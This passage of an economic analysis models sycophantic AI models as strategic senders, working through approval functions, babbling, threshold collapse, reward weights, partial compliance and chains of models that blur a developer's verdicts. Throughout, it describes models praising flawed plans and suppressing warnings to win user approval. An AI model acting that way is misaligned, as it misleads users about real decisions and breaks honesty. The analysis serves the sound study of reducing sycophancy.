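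With a strictly concave function, which curves downward, every such line lies below the graph, so the model's answers cannot lead users to different beliefs. If v(q) = √q and the prior is 0.3, average approval is 0.55 when the model reveals nothing and 0.3 when it tells the truth. Good news would raise approval by 0.45 for 30 users in 100, but bad news would lower it by 0.55 for the other 70, so the model babbles. Babbling need not look like flattery, since the model would get the same approval by telling every user that the plan has both promise and risks as by telling them all that it is brilliant.

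The fourth shape is a threshold. The model earns approval of 1 if the user ends up with q of at least t, and 0 otherwise. The table sets t at 0.5.

| Approval function | Approval for full honesty, prior 0.3 | Highest approval available, prior 0.3 | Decision value, prior 0.3 | Decision value, prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, q | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Convex, q² | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
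| User's decision payoff | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Strictly concave, √q | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |

Approval rises with good news in every row, so people's preference for good news does not by itself imply that advice will be worthless. The value of advice depends on the shape of the approval function, and there is little evidence about that shape. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, and that users preferred sycophantic responses. Those results support a rising approval function, but they don't show whether it rises in a straight line, a curve or a jump.

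### Threshold approval and collapse

Threshold approval is a reasonable guess for a thumbs-up button, which records that an answer cleared some bar but not by how much. Under a threshold of 0.5, a line from a belief below 0.5 to one above it passes under the graph at 0.5, where approval has already jumped to 1. Two beliefs therefore get through only if both are below 0.5, both are at least 0.5, or the higher one is exactly 0.5. (The simple form of the theorem needs a graph without jumps. An appendix extends it by letting each party settle for slightly less than its best, and the figures here are the limit as that slack shrinks to nothing.)

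At a prior of 0.3, the most informative surviving pair of beliefs is 0 after criticism and 0.5 after praise. Out of 100 plans, the model praises all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 flawed ones. That is 3/7 of the flawed plans, the same fraction of innocent defendants that the prosecutor incriminates in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The user launches after praise and earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. Since the model praises 60 percent of plans, its advice is worth 0.06 per plan, a third of the value of the developer's verdicts.

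At a prior of 0.6, the advice has no value to the user. The user's belief is already high enough for the model to earn full approval, and only bad news could change that. No surviving report leaves the user's belief below 0.5, and the user launches at any belief above 0.4. The model could still separate some excellent plans from the rest, leaving users with beliefs of 0.5 or 1, but everyone would launch anyway. This is collapse, meaning that reports may carry information but none of it changes what the user does. As a result, users who are about to launch can't get a warning, even though they need one most.

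The value of the advice depends on how t, where approval starts, compares with c, where launching starts. If t equals c, praise leaves the user undecided about launching, and the advice has no value at any prior. Praising 30 of the flawed plans in the earlier table of 100 business plans had the same effect. If t is higher than c, the advice has some value for priors below t and none for priors above it.

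A threshold below c is less restrictive. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and users approve whenever their final belief is at least 0.2. Out of 100 plans, the developer could ask the model to call 50 of the 60 sound ones "sound" and the other 10, along with the 40 flawed ones, "doubtful". A user told "doubtful" has a 0.2 belief that the plan is sound, so they stay out but still approve. The advice is worth 0.1. If the developer asked for full honesty instead, the model could earn the same approval by telling everyone nothing, so the softened design is safer here. However, it withholds praise from some users with sound plans, which many developers would find hard to defend.

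Real approval probably rises gradually with the user's belief instead of jumping at a single point. A smoother version, v(q) = 3q² − 2q³, rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. With this curve, the test shows that the most informative surviving beliefs are 0 and 0.75, as long as the prior is below 0.75. At a prior of 0.3, the model praises only 1/7 of flawed plans and the advice is worth 0.14. At 0.6, it praises half of them and the advice is worth 0.08. Smoothing the threshold reduces the damage, but very optimistic users, those with priors above 0.75, still learn nothing.

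*Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) gives a more general condition under which all information is lost. It studies two political debaters, the second of whom can only obscure what the first reveals. Silence is an equilibrium if no report would make one debater better off than silence without making the other worse off. The same argument applies here because the model passes on a report only if it does at least as well as it would with silence. If every such report left the developer no better off than silence, the developer would gain nothing by disclosing. For example, at a prior of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, silence already earns full approval, and any report that keeps full approval leaves the user's choice unchanged.

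The same economists show that obscuring removes all information, whatever the prior, if the debaters' interests are strictly opposed. An approval-seeking model's interests are rarely strictly opposed to the user's. With the concave function it still babbles at every prior, simply because bad news lowers its approval more than good news raises it.

Real models may do worse than these results suggest. A committed model stops at 3/7 of the flawed plans to keep informed users' approval, but a model trained against a fixed reward may go past that point. The 0.06 figure is best read as what a model with this approval function could deliver, not as a forecast.

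### How much weight the user's results need

Since the user's decision payoff is convex, a developer could mix some of it into the reward. Suppose the reward puts weight w on the user's decision payoff and 1 − w on threshold approval, with t at least c. Now take one flawed plan. If the model praises it rather than criticising it, the model gains 1 − w in approval. The user launches and loses c, which costs the model w times c. The model does best by being honest if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

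w · c ≥ 1 − w, or w ≥ 1/(1 + c).

The straight-line test gives the same answer. At the threshold, the line from belief 0 to belief 1 has height t(1 − wc), and the graph has height w(t − c) + (1 − w). The line minus the graph is (1 − t)(w(1 + c) − 1), which is at least zero exactly when w is at least 1/(1 + c).

With c at 0.4, the weight must be at least 0.71. This minimum doesn't depend on the prior or the exact threshold, so the developer doesn't need to know either. Flattery is harder to remove by this method when each piece of bad advice does less harm. If launching costs only 0.1, the weight must be at least 0.91, because a user who wrongly launches loses little and preventing that mistake adds little to the model's payoff. If launching costs 0.9, a weight of 0.53 is enough.

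A weight just below the threshold gives none of the benefit. At a prior of 0.3 and a weight just under 0.71, the model goes back to praising 3/7 of flawed plans, and the decision value drops from 0.18 to 0.06. At a prior of 0.6, the value drops from 0.16 to zero. A developer who raised the weight gradually from zero and measured the results at each step might see no improvement for a long time and give up too early.

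The required weight is higher when verdicts are uncertain. Suppose one in five of the plans that the developer's rules identify as weak would succeed anyway. The user then loses an average of 0.2, instead of 0.4, when the model praises such a plan. If r is the chance that a criticised plan is sound, the weight must be at least 1/(1 + c − r), which here is 0.83. As r approaches c, the required weight approaches 1. This is a problem for business plans and personal decisions, where few verdicts are certain. The required weight is also higher when users are easily pleased. If verdicts are certain but the threshold is 0.2, which is below the cost of launching, the weight must be at least 0.87.

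The calculation puts approval and payoff on comparable scales by setting both full approval and the return from a sound plan to 1. A weight of 0.71 has no meaning without such a scale, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real chatbot. Observing the decision payoff at all is a harder problem. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight more heavily, is an imperfect substitute, partly because a user who gave up a sound plan on the model's advice may never learn that it was sound. A penalty on praise for flawed plans, like the one Shapira and colleagues proposed for agreement with false beliefs, could serve the same purpose as the term w · c without waiting for results, provided the developer can tell which plans are flawed.

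### A model that complies some of the time

So far the model has followed one fixed rule designed to maximise approval. A trained model might instead follow the developer's design in some conversations and flatter in others, depending on details of the prompt that the user can't interpret.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a similar problem. A head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With some probability the bank carries out the report as announced, and otherwise the head of state secretly dictates the message. The firm sees the message but not where it came from. In the adaptation here, the sender is the developer, who is sincere, and the model corrupts the report instead. The model follows a fully honest design with probability x and otherwise says "sound".

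At a prior of 0.3, praise goes to all the sound plans and to a share 1 − x of the flawed ones. The informed user's belief after praise is

q = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 · (1 − x)).

This falls below 0.4 once x is less than about 0.36, and praise then no longer persuades anyone to launch. Warnings stay fully credible at any x above zero, because the model outputs "flawed" only when it follows the design.

| Compliance x | Belief after praise, prior 0.3 | Decision value, prior 0.3 | Decision value, prior 0.6 |
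|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.03 |

If praise has lost its effect, credible warnings are useless to users with a prior of 0.3, who weren't going to launch anyway. For users with a prior of 0.6, warnings provide all the decision value, which is 0.16 times x. Those users launch unless the model warns them, so each warning avoids the loss from a failed launch. The threshold model did the reverse, keeping some value for the doubtful user and none for the confident one. Two models that praise the same number of flawed plans overall could therefore harm different people, depending on whether they suppress warnings consistently or let some through.

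The compliance needed for praise to count rises quickly as sound plans become rarer. If only 10 in 100 plans were sound, the model would have to follow the design 83 percent of the time. Only its behaviour on flawed plans matters, because it calls sound plans "sound" whether or not it follows the design. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their theorem to cases like this, where credibility varies with the facts.

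Decision value declines smoothly in the table, but launches rise from 30 in 100 under full compliance to 75 in 100 just above the cut-off, then fall to zero. The rise occurs because more users act on undeserved praise. A developer that judged its model by how many users followed its suggestions would see steady growth until users stopped listening to it.

Lipnowski and colleagues find the same kind of sudden drop in the central bank example. The firm starts out 50 percent sure that the economy is good, and makes a large investment, counted as 2, if it becomes at least 75 percent sure. At a credibility of 2/3, a fully revealing report gets the leader 4/3 on average. Just below 2/3, even a fully revealing report cannot persuade the firm to invest heavily, and the leader gets 1, the same as from staying silent. Such drops can occur whenever the truth would not get the sender its favourite response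 in some state of the world. They rarely occur near full credibility, though, so small lapses usually do little damage. In the business-plan example, one lapse in 100 flawed plans lowers the average payoff by less than 0.003.

Their example also shows what they call productive mistrust, where the firm can benefit from a less credible report. Under full credibility, the leader commissions a vague report and the firm does no better than it would with no report. At a credibility of 2/3, the leader has to commission a franker report to be believed, and the firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. An unreliable model could push a self-interested developer toward a franker design in the same way. It can't have this effect on a developer that was already asking for full honesty, and in the business-plan example each loss of compliance leaves the user worse off until there is no benefit left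 to lose.

### What one naive user in a hundred does to linear approval

Praising everything raises a naive user's average belief from 0.3 to 1, so linear approval can be harmful. It looked harmless because the model can't change an informed user's average belief.

Suppose one user in 100 is naive and the model can't tell which. The other 99 give the same approval on average whatever rule the model follows, so it can gain more only by praising more flawed plans to win the naive user's approval, and it ends up praising every plan. Informed users each lose advice worth 0.18, and the naive user launches every plan and loses 0.1 on average. A tiny share of naive users is enough to ruin the advice for everyone because, in the linear case, the model would be indifferent between rules without them.

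For the same reason, the incentive is easy to remove. With one naive user in 100 and a prior of 0.3, putting about 4 percent of the weight on users' decision payoffs makes honesty the better choice again. If every user is naive, the required weight is again 1/(1 + c), or 71 percent, whether approval is linear or has a threshold. It therefore helps to know the share of naive users before choosing a reward. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* gives some reason to think this share isn't tiny, since sycophancy raised people's trust in the models, and informed users would have trusted them less.

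Sophisticated users can sometimes still learn the truth when other users are naive. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study financial analysts who want investors to be somewhat more optimistic than the facts justify. The analysts exaggerate. Investors who take the recommendation literally pay too much, while those who allow for the bias infer the truth from the inflated recommendation. In a related model, in *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) find that communication is more precise when the receiver may be naive than when everyone is known to be strategic.

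Informed investors can decode the exaggeration because the scale has no top. An analyst with better news can always make a bigger claim, so different facts still produce different messages. When the scale does have a top, Kartik and colleagues note, messages reveal the facts only up to a certain level, above which different facts can produce the same message. A model that can only rate plans "sound" or "flawed" has no higher rating for good plans once it has rated bad ones sound. Finer ratings might preserve some distinctions, at least among weaker plans, if the model earned the most approval by making users only a little too hopeful. If it earned more approval for every increase in hope, finer ratings would not help, since it would give every plan the top one.

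## Messages passed along a chain when nobody is bound by a reporting rule

The straight-line test assumed that the model was committed to a reporting rule. Without that commitment, its reports are cheap talk. If approval depends only on the user's belief, every message the model uses must earn the same approval, as Wolitzky's MIT OpenCourseWare slides point out, because otherwise the model would always send the better one. When approval rises steadily with belief, all those messages must therefore leave the user with the same belief, so they convey no information. This holds even for linear and convex approval, which let a committed model pass on the whole truth, and at a prior of 0.3 the value of the advice falls from 0.18 to zero.

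Threshold approval holds up better. With the threshold at 0.5, the model earns nothing at any belief below 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer one such belief to another. Reports that leave users with a belief of 0 or just under 0.5 remain possible, and they are still worth almost 0.06. But this requires the model to praise the right share of flawed plans although it is indifferent about whether to praise them.

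But developers usually train a model on several reward signals. If one of them measures accuracy, exaggeration lowers that reward, and the model may score highest overall by making users only slightly too hopeful. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the standard formal model of such a partial conflict of interest.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models this game. An expert knows a number θ, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expert wants a decision maker's estimate, a, to exceed θ by b, the bias. In the most common version, the decision maker loses (a − θ)² and the expert loses (a − θ − b)². Here θ can stand for the quality of a business plan.

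The expert cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the user believed such reports, the expert would add b to each one. Vaguer claims can be credible because they don't allow small exaggerations. With b = 0.1, an expert can truthfully say whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the user then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. For a plan at exactly 0.3, the expert would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so the expert has no reason to misreport which side of 0.3 a plan is on.

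Each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b, so few fit. At most two fit when b = 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, the only outcome is babbling, in which messages carry no information.

### The condition for passing a message on

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies a chain of intermediaries who each care about the receiver's final action and have not committed to any reporting rule. Its simplest results concern pure-strategy equilibria, in which everyone always responds to the same information in the same way and nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

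Take any outcome of this kind that direct talk could produce. It survives the chain if every intermediary passes a test, which Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk*, write with integrals. In terms of averages, it is

E[u(y, θ) | θ in Θ(y)] ≥ E[u(y′, θ) | θ in Θ(y)]

for every pair of estimates y and y′ that the receiver might end up with. Here u is the intermediary's payoff and Θ(y) is the set of facts that lead to the estimate y. An intermediary who knows only that the facts lie in that set must not prefer to send the message that leads to y′.

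The test is the same wherever an intermediary stands in the chain, so the order of intermediaries doesn't matter. If an intermediary fails the test, a more biased one with the same lean also fails, so more bias never lets more information through. The test can only rule out outcomes that direct talk allowed, so adding intermediaries cannot improve on it.

Now suppose that the developer has no bias and the model wants the user's estimate to be too high by b. The developer is also free of commitment, like a company whose system prompts users never see and which can rewrite them at any time. The developer tells the model which interval a plan falls in. If the average plan in that interval has quality m, the model would like the user to estimate m + b. It passes the message on if the next estimate up, m′, is no closer to m + b than m is, which means that

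m′ − m ≥ 2b.

Adjacent estimates must therefore be at least 2b apart. An unbiased developer assigns each plan to the nearest estimate, which makes all the intervals the same width. With N equal intervals, the estimates are 1/N apart, so N can be at most 1/(2b).

The table compares this model with an expert who has the same bias but talks to the user directly. The error columns show how much lower the user's average squared error is than if the user estimated 0.5 for every plan.

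| Bias b | Intervals that survive the model | Error removed | Intervals from a biased expert speaking directly | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 99% | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 96% | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 75% | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 75% | 1 (babbling) | 0% |
| 0.30 | 1 (babbling) | 0% | 1 (babbling) | 0% |

The intermediary does less damage than the expert because it has less information. At b = 0.1, a model that has received only the message "second interval of five" is biased toward raising the user's estimate by 0.1, but the smallest lie available raises it by 0.2. The expert has each plan's exact position, so it can misreport any plan near a boundary to its advantage.

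This is less reassuring about chatbots than it looks, because a chatbot reads the plan itself and so knows much more about it than it would learn from a coarse grade. If nothing binds the chatbot to the developer's verdict, it resembles the expert in the right-hand columns more than the intermediary in the left-hand ones.

The size of b depends on the reward. If the reward puts weight w on accuracy, measured as −(a − θ)², and 1 − w on approval that rises linearly with the user's estimate a, the model does best when the estimate is θ + b, where b = (1 − w)/(2w). A bias of 0.1 corresponds to an accuracy weight of 0.83, and a bias of 0.25 to a weight of two-thirds. Below two-thirds, no information gets through, even in the left-hand columns. A committed model with linear approval and informed users needed no weight on accuracy, so most of the harm here comes from the lack of commitment.

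When b = 0, the model shares the user's interests and the minimum gap between estimates is zero, so the model passes on verdicts however fine-grained they are. It cannot correct a biased developer's reports, because it can pass on only what the developer chose to reveal.

### How noise can make a sender more candid

Any of the three results can fail in mixed equilibria, where an intermediary sometimes randomises between messages. An unreliable intermediary can even make communication possible where a reliable one could not.

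*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces this idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in one of two possible situations and stays silent in the other. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender stayed silent or the pigeon got lost. With a reliable pigeon, silence would reveal as much as a message, which in this example is enough to rule out honest communication, so both parties are better off with the unreliable one.

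Blume and colleagues add the same sort of accident to the Crawford–Sobel model by occasionally replacing the expert's message with a random one. A small amount of this noise can improve the outcome at almost every level of bias. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) find in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the best neutral mediator has to add noise whenever the bias, b, is below 1/2. A mediator that only relayed or withheld reports would not help, because the expert could do the same alone. Even the best mediator beats a long direct conversation only when b is between 1/8 and 1/2, and beyond 1/2 no form of communication helps.

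A neutral mediator adds noise on purpose to help the decision maker, but a biased intermediary will randomise only if two messages suit it equally well. Ambrus and colleagues give exact formulas for when that happens. One of their cases, with the directions reversed, fits a cautious developer and a flattering model.

Suppose the developer fears blame for failed ventures and wants users' estimates to be 0.3 too low, while the model is biased toward estimates that are 0.1 too high. With a bias that large, the developer could tell users nothing useful directly. With the model as intermediary, the developer can call a plan "strong" if θ is above 0.8 and "weak" otherwise. The model always passes on "strong", and it changes "weak" to "strong" 37.5 percent of the time. Users who hear "weak" estimate 0.4, and users who hear "strong" estimate 0.6.

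No one gains by deviating from this arrangement. After a "weak" verdict, the average plan is worth 0.4, so the model's preferred estimate is 0.5 and both messages serve it equally well. The developer's preferred estimate at θ = 0.8 is also 0.5, so the developer is willing to set the cutoff there. Without the model's flattery, "strong" would raise users' estimate to 0.9, far more than the developer could accept for a plan just above the cutoff. The flattery reduces the effect of "strong" on users' estimate, which makes a grudging developer willing to use the word.

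The reports remove only 12 percent of the user's error, but without the model none would be removed. By the same formulas, a model with a bias of about 0.13 would remove 16 percent, which is also the most that any neutral mediator could achieve with this developer. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves in general that whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator does as well for the decision maker as the best neutral one.

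According to Ambrus and colleagues, a model could upgrade exactly 37.5 percent of weak verdicts without randomising. If its bias varies slightly in ways that outsiders can't observe, it can upgrade every weak verdict when the bias is a little high and none when it is a little low. To outsiders, this looks like chance. A chatbot whose flattery depends on small details of the prompt would look similarly random.

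The exact rate at which the model flatters also matters less than it seems, provided the developer adapts to it. Suppose the model upgrades one weak verdict in five out of habit. The developer then does best by drawing its line at about 0.84, and the reports remove about 15 percent of the user's error. The benefit requires a developer that wants users to be too pessimistic, and users who know how often the model flatters. It does not require a model that plays strategic games well, which the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' tests did not.

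### A developer that also wants users to be hopeful

A developer that sells services to new businesses would instead lean in the same direction as a sycophantic model. Ivanov's helpful mediator leans against the expert. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, note that Ivanov also rules out any improvement from a mediator who is unbiased or who leans the same way as the expert but less strongly. They find an example in which a mediator who is *more* biased than the expert, in the same direction, does help.

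In their example, the truth could be a plan's score, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The developer wants the user's estimate to exceed the true score by between 0.5 and 1. If the developer speaks to the user directly, it can reveal only whether the score is 0. It can't credibly report a score of exactly 1, because it would also report 1 for a plan that scores 0.

Suppose we add a model that reports honestly with probability p and otherwise inflates, turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into "2 or 3". With p = 0.9 and a developer bias of 0.6, a user who knows about the inflation and allows for it estimates 0 after hearing 0, 0.9 after hearing 1, and about 2.4 after hearing "2 or 3".

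When a plan scores 0, the developer's ideal estimate is 0.6. If the developer tells the model the truth, the user's estimate ends up at 0 nine times in ten and at 0.9 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.33. If it claims a 1, the user's estimate usually ends up at 0.9, which the developer would like, but one time in ten the model inflates the claim further and the estimate ends up at 2.4. The average loss is then 0.42. The developer therefore tells the truth, because it cannot trust the model not to inflate a claim that is already exaggerated.

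The developer now separates 0 from 1, and the user's average squared error falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, even though the model sometimes inflates the message. The developer also gains because, as Goltsman and colleagues point out, with squared losses and an informed user, the developer's average loss always equals the user's average loss plus b². Before seeing a plan, the developer would therefore like the user to be as well informed as possible, but once it sees a weak plan, it would rather exaggerate.

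A sycophantic model could in principle keep a self-interested developer honest, but only under narrow conditions. For this construction to work, the model has to be honest at least 70 percent of the time. At p = 0.9, the developer's bias must be between 0.5 and 0.64, and if the bias is above 1, the model cannot help. Most important, the developer must dislike too much optimism. A company that earned a fee from every launch would welcome the model inflating its claims a second time, so it would have no reason to hold back.

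It would be much simpler for a developer that gains on average from informed users to commit to telling the whole truth, which would reduce the user's error to zero in this example. A rule that outsiders can check would do that far more reliably than a model that flatters at the right rate. The sycophantic model is useful here only because the developer cannot make a binding commitment.

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila had pairs of people negotiate over a shared resource. Each person privately knew their own strength, which determined what they would get in a conflict. Some sent messages about their strength to each other, and others sent them to a mediator. People were significantly more sincere with the mediator, as the theory predicts, but they did not settle peacefully more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the theoretically best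 programme. The best outcome was very sensitive to small departures from the truth. The game differs from a developer's chain because both sides had private information, but it shows that greater candour toward an intermediary does not guarantee a better result.

### When the model cannot see the developer's rule

*Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) again binds the sender and the intermediary to reporting rules, but they choose those rules at the same time, so the intermediary cannot respond to the sender's choice. The receiver sees both rules. A model that finished training before its developer rewrote the system prompt is in a somewhat similar position to the intermediary, although the developer can test the model before rewriting the prompt.

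With this small change in timing, babbling is always a possible outcome, whatever the two parties want. The model loses nothing by ignoring the developer's verdicts if they carry no information, and the developer loses nothing by making them uninformative if the model ignores them. In Arieli and colleagues' chain, the sender commits first and can avoid babbling by announcing something better, but here neither party can avoid it alone. If either party's payoff is a strictly concave function of the receiver's belief, babbling is the only outcome.

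As under the straight-line test, the sender never gains from the intermediary in Kosenko's model, but the receiver sometimes does. In one example, the receiver starts with a belief of 0.3, and the sender most wants that belief to end at 0.2 or 0.5. Almost any other belief between 0.2 and 0.955 is very bad for the sender. The intermediary's rule turns good news into bad half the time and bad news into good 1% of the time. The sender could still steer one of the two possible beliefs to a favourite value, but the other would then fall in the range the sender wants to avoid. The sender therefore does best by disclosing everything, which leaves the receiver's belief at just under 0.2 or at about 0.955. The receiver learns more than the sender wanted to reveal, even though the intermediary can only destroy information.

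This example doesn't much resemble a sycophantic chatbot, because the intermediary suppresses good news and the sender's tastes are peculiar. Kosenko also proves that an intermediary never makes the reports strictly more informative than direct persuasion would in a much more ordinary case, where the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always prefers the same one. A user deciding whether to launch, advised by a developer that profits from launches, is in that position. An intermediary that shares the receiver's preferences doesn't make the reports more informative either. As at b = 0, it would pass everything on, so the sender would go back to revealing only what it liked.

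These intermediaries get all their information from the sender. *Mediated (anti)persuasive communication* (Murra-Anton and Serrano, 2025) studies an intermediary that, like a language model, also has its own information. Communicating that information improves the receiver's expected result only if it is accurate enough. The receiver does not benefit if the sender has this private information instead.

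## A second model in the chain, and a route around the first

A chatbot's answer may pass through two models before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes one model that reads a full order history and sends the main model a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments). Similarly, a summariser could read a business plan and apply the developer's rules, and an answering model could turn the summary into a reply. If the answering model never sees the plan, it can be vague only about what the summary contains.

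When everyone commits to a reporting rule, a single intermediary can never raise the sender's best payoff, but Arieli and colleagues show that adding a second sometimes can.

### What gets past two models

The answering model sees the summariser's rule before choosing its own, so the summariser has to anticipate that model's response. The analysis therefore works backward from the user.

Let μ be the spread of beliefs that a design would produce, meaning the beliefs users would end up with and the share of users at each. The spread survives from model i onward if it survives every model after i and

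E_μ[vᵢ(q)] ≥ E_ν[vᵢ(q)]

for every garbling ν of μ that would also survive every model after i. A garbling that a later model would blur again is no temptation, because users would never end up with those beliefs. For the last model in the chain, every garbling counts. The developer's best payoff is the highest it can get from a spread that survives the whole chain and averages to the prior.

In their first example, the prior is 1/2, and the sender does best if the receiver learns the truth, with a belief of 0 or 1. If the first mediator were the only one, it would leave the receiver's belief at 0.25 with probability 2/3 and at 1 with probability 1/3. Out of 100 plans, it would call 33 of the 50 sound ones "sound" and group the other 17 with the 50 flawed ones, so it would underrate some sound plans but not flatter any flawed ones.

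The second mediator earns nothing when the receiver's belief is 0.25. It passes on a pair of beliefs on either side of 1/2 only if one is very close to 0 and the other very close to 1. If the first mediator sent the pair 0.25 and 1, the second could not blur them into a belief close to 0, so it would pass on nothing and leave the receiver at 1/2. The first mediator does better with the full truth than with anything else the second would pass on, so both pass on the full truth.

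### Whether a second sycophantic model would help

To protect the verdicts in this way, the answering model has to pass them on when they arrive intact, but blur them further when the summariser has already blurred them, in a way that leaves the summariser worse off.

Two models with the same approval function fail this test. If the answering model would pass on a spread of beliefs, no garbling of it earns more approval, so the summariser would pass it on too. If the answering model would not pass it on, the spread never reaches the summariser. A chain of two such models, or ten, therefore lets through exactly what one would alone.

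Different approval thresholds don't help either. When beliefs all fall on one side of a threshold model's threshold, the model passes them on, and blurring can't move any of them to the other side. An answering model of this type therefore never penalises a summariser for blurring, and it can easily do further damage. Suppose, as before, that a sound plan returns 1, launching costs 0.4, and 60 in 100 plans are sound. A summariser that earns approval only when the user's belief reaches 0.8 would praise the 60 sound plans and 15 of the flawed ones, and its advice would be worth 0.10 per plan. Adding an answering model with a threshold of 0.5 would reduce that value to zero.

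The chain can still protect users even if both models earn more approval from more hopeful users. Suppose 30 in 100 plans are sound, and the summariser earns approval of 1 from each user whose belief that their plan is sound reaches 0.6. On its own, it would praise the 30 sound plans and 20 flawed ones. The answering model earns 0.45 if the user's belief is at least 0.5, and 1 only if the user is certain. If the summariser passes it those 50 praised plans, the answering model does better by praising 10 more flawed ones, because it earns 27 from 60 users at a belief of 0.5 but only 22.5 from 50 users at 0.6. But then no user reaches 0.6, and the summariser earns nothing. If the summariser sends the true verdicts instead, the answering model earns 30 by passing them on, more than it could earn by blurring them. The summariser also earns 30, the most it can get with the answering model in the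 chain, so both models are honest and the advice is worth its full 0.18.

This arrangement is fragile. If the answering model's partial approval started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would pass on the summariser's flattery unchanged. The summariser must also have learned that its flattery backfires, which requires training the two models together on what the final user thinks.

The developer could also skip the summariser and give its verdicts directly to the answering model. This could work at least as well, because any spread that survives the chain must also survive the answering model. A protective second model is therefore useful only when the developer needs the summariser, perhaps because only it can handle long documents.

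Buying the second model from another company may not give a developer different preferences. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, and a simulated user then disagreed with each answer. Every model gave up correct answers, in 13 to 27.5 percent of all trials, and became less accurate overall. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the counts of changed answers imply an average accuracy loss of about 13 percentage points, but the paper reports 6. The experiment didn't involve a chain of models and gives little evidence about the shape of anyone's approval function, but it suggests that models from different companies share a tendency to side with the user.

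Having one model question the other is not a safe remedy either. The models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when Jittham merely asked whether they were sure.

### Three verdicts for two possible facts

Two verdicts were enough with one intermediary, but Arieli and colleagues give a second example in which two intermediaries make a third necessary.

The prior is 0.25. The sender gains most if the receiver's final belief is 0.5, a little if it is 0.25, and nothing if it is 0 or 1. The first mediator gains nothing at 0 or 0.5, something at 0.25, and six times that at 1. The second mediator passes on a spread only if every belief in it is at most 0.5, every belief is at least 0.5, or every belief is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

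If the sender spoke directly, it would produce a belief of 0 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half. The first mediator would gain nothing from either belief, so it would combine the two groups and produce a belief of 0.25 in every case, which the second mediator would pass on. To prevent this, the sender has to give the first mediator something better than a belief of 0.25 in every case. The first mediator values a belief of 1 six times as much as a belief of 0.25, so at least one case in six must end with a belief of 1.

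The best design puts the belief that a plan is sound at 0 in 2/3 of cases, at 0.5 in 1/6 and at 1 in 1/6. Out of 12 plans, three of them sound, the developer would call eight flawed plans "flawed", two sound plans "sound", and the remaining sound plan and flawed plan "uncertain". The developer gains nothing from the "sound" verdicts, but without them the "uncertain" verdicts would not get through. The second mediator is also needed, because it would not pass on beliefs of 0.25 and 1 together. Without it, the first mediator could keep its cases at 1 and still make the other verdicts less informative.

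No design with two verdicts works here. Verdicts that produce beliefs of 0 and 0.5 give the first mediator nothing, and verdicts that produce beliefs of 0 and 1 give the sender nothing. The sender would have to stay silent, which can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of what three verdicts achieve.

A developer that wants users to decide well has no reason to want them at 0.5, so the example is a poor guide to which verdicts to use. It does show that the straight-line test, which checks verdicts two at a time, is not enough for a chain, because the verdicts' frequencies also matter. Arieli and colleagues do not know whether any finite number of verdicts is always enough with two mediators.

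### An assistant that shares the organisation's goals

If approval-seeking causes the blurring, we might expect a model with the developer's own goals to forward everything. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) studies an AI assistant of this kind that passes messages between two workers in a firm.

In the paper's leading example, the workers are regional managers. Each knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less, and each privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. The assistant knows a company-wide forecast that determines how large the response should be. The firm commits in advance to how much of the forecast the assistant will announce. The managers then send unverifiable reports through the assistant, and each chooses an action, with a penalty if the two actions differ. The paper assumes the assistant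 shares the firm's objective.

Sinchaisri and Wang prove that if managers have no incentive to misreport when the assistant forwards their reports unchanged, the assistant has no incentive to alter a report. The firm's loss from swapping one report for another is half the manager's loss from the same misreport, plus an amount that grows with the square of the change in the colleague's estimate, and neither part can be negative.

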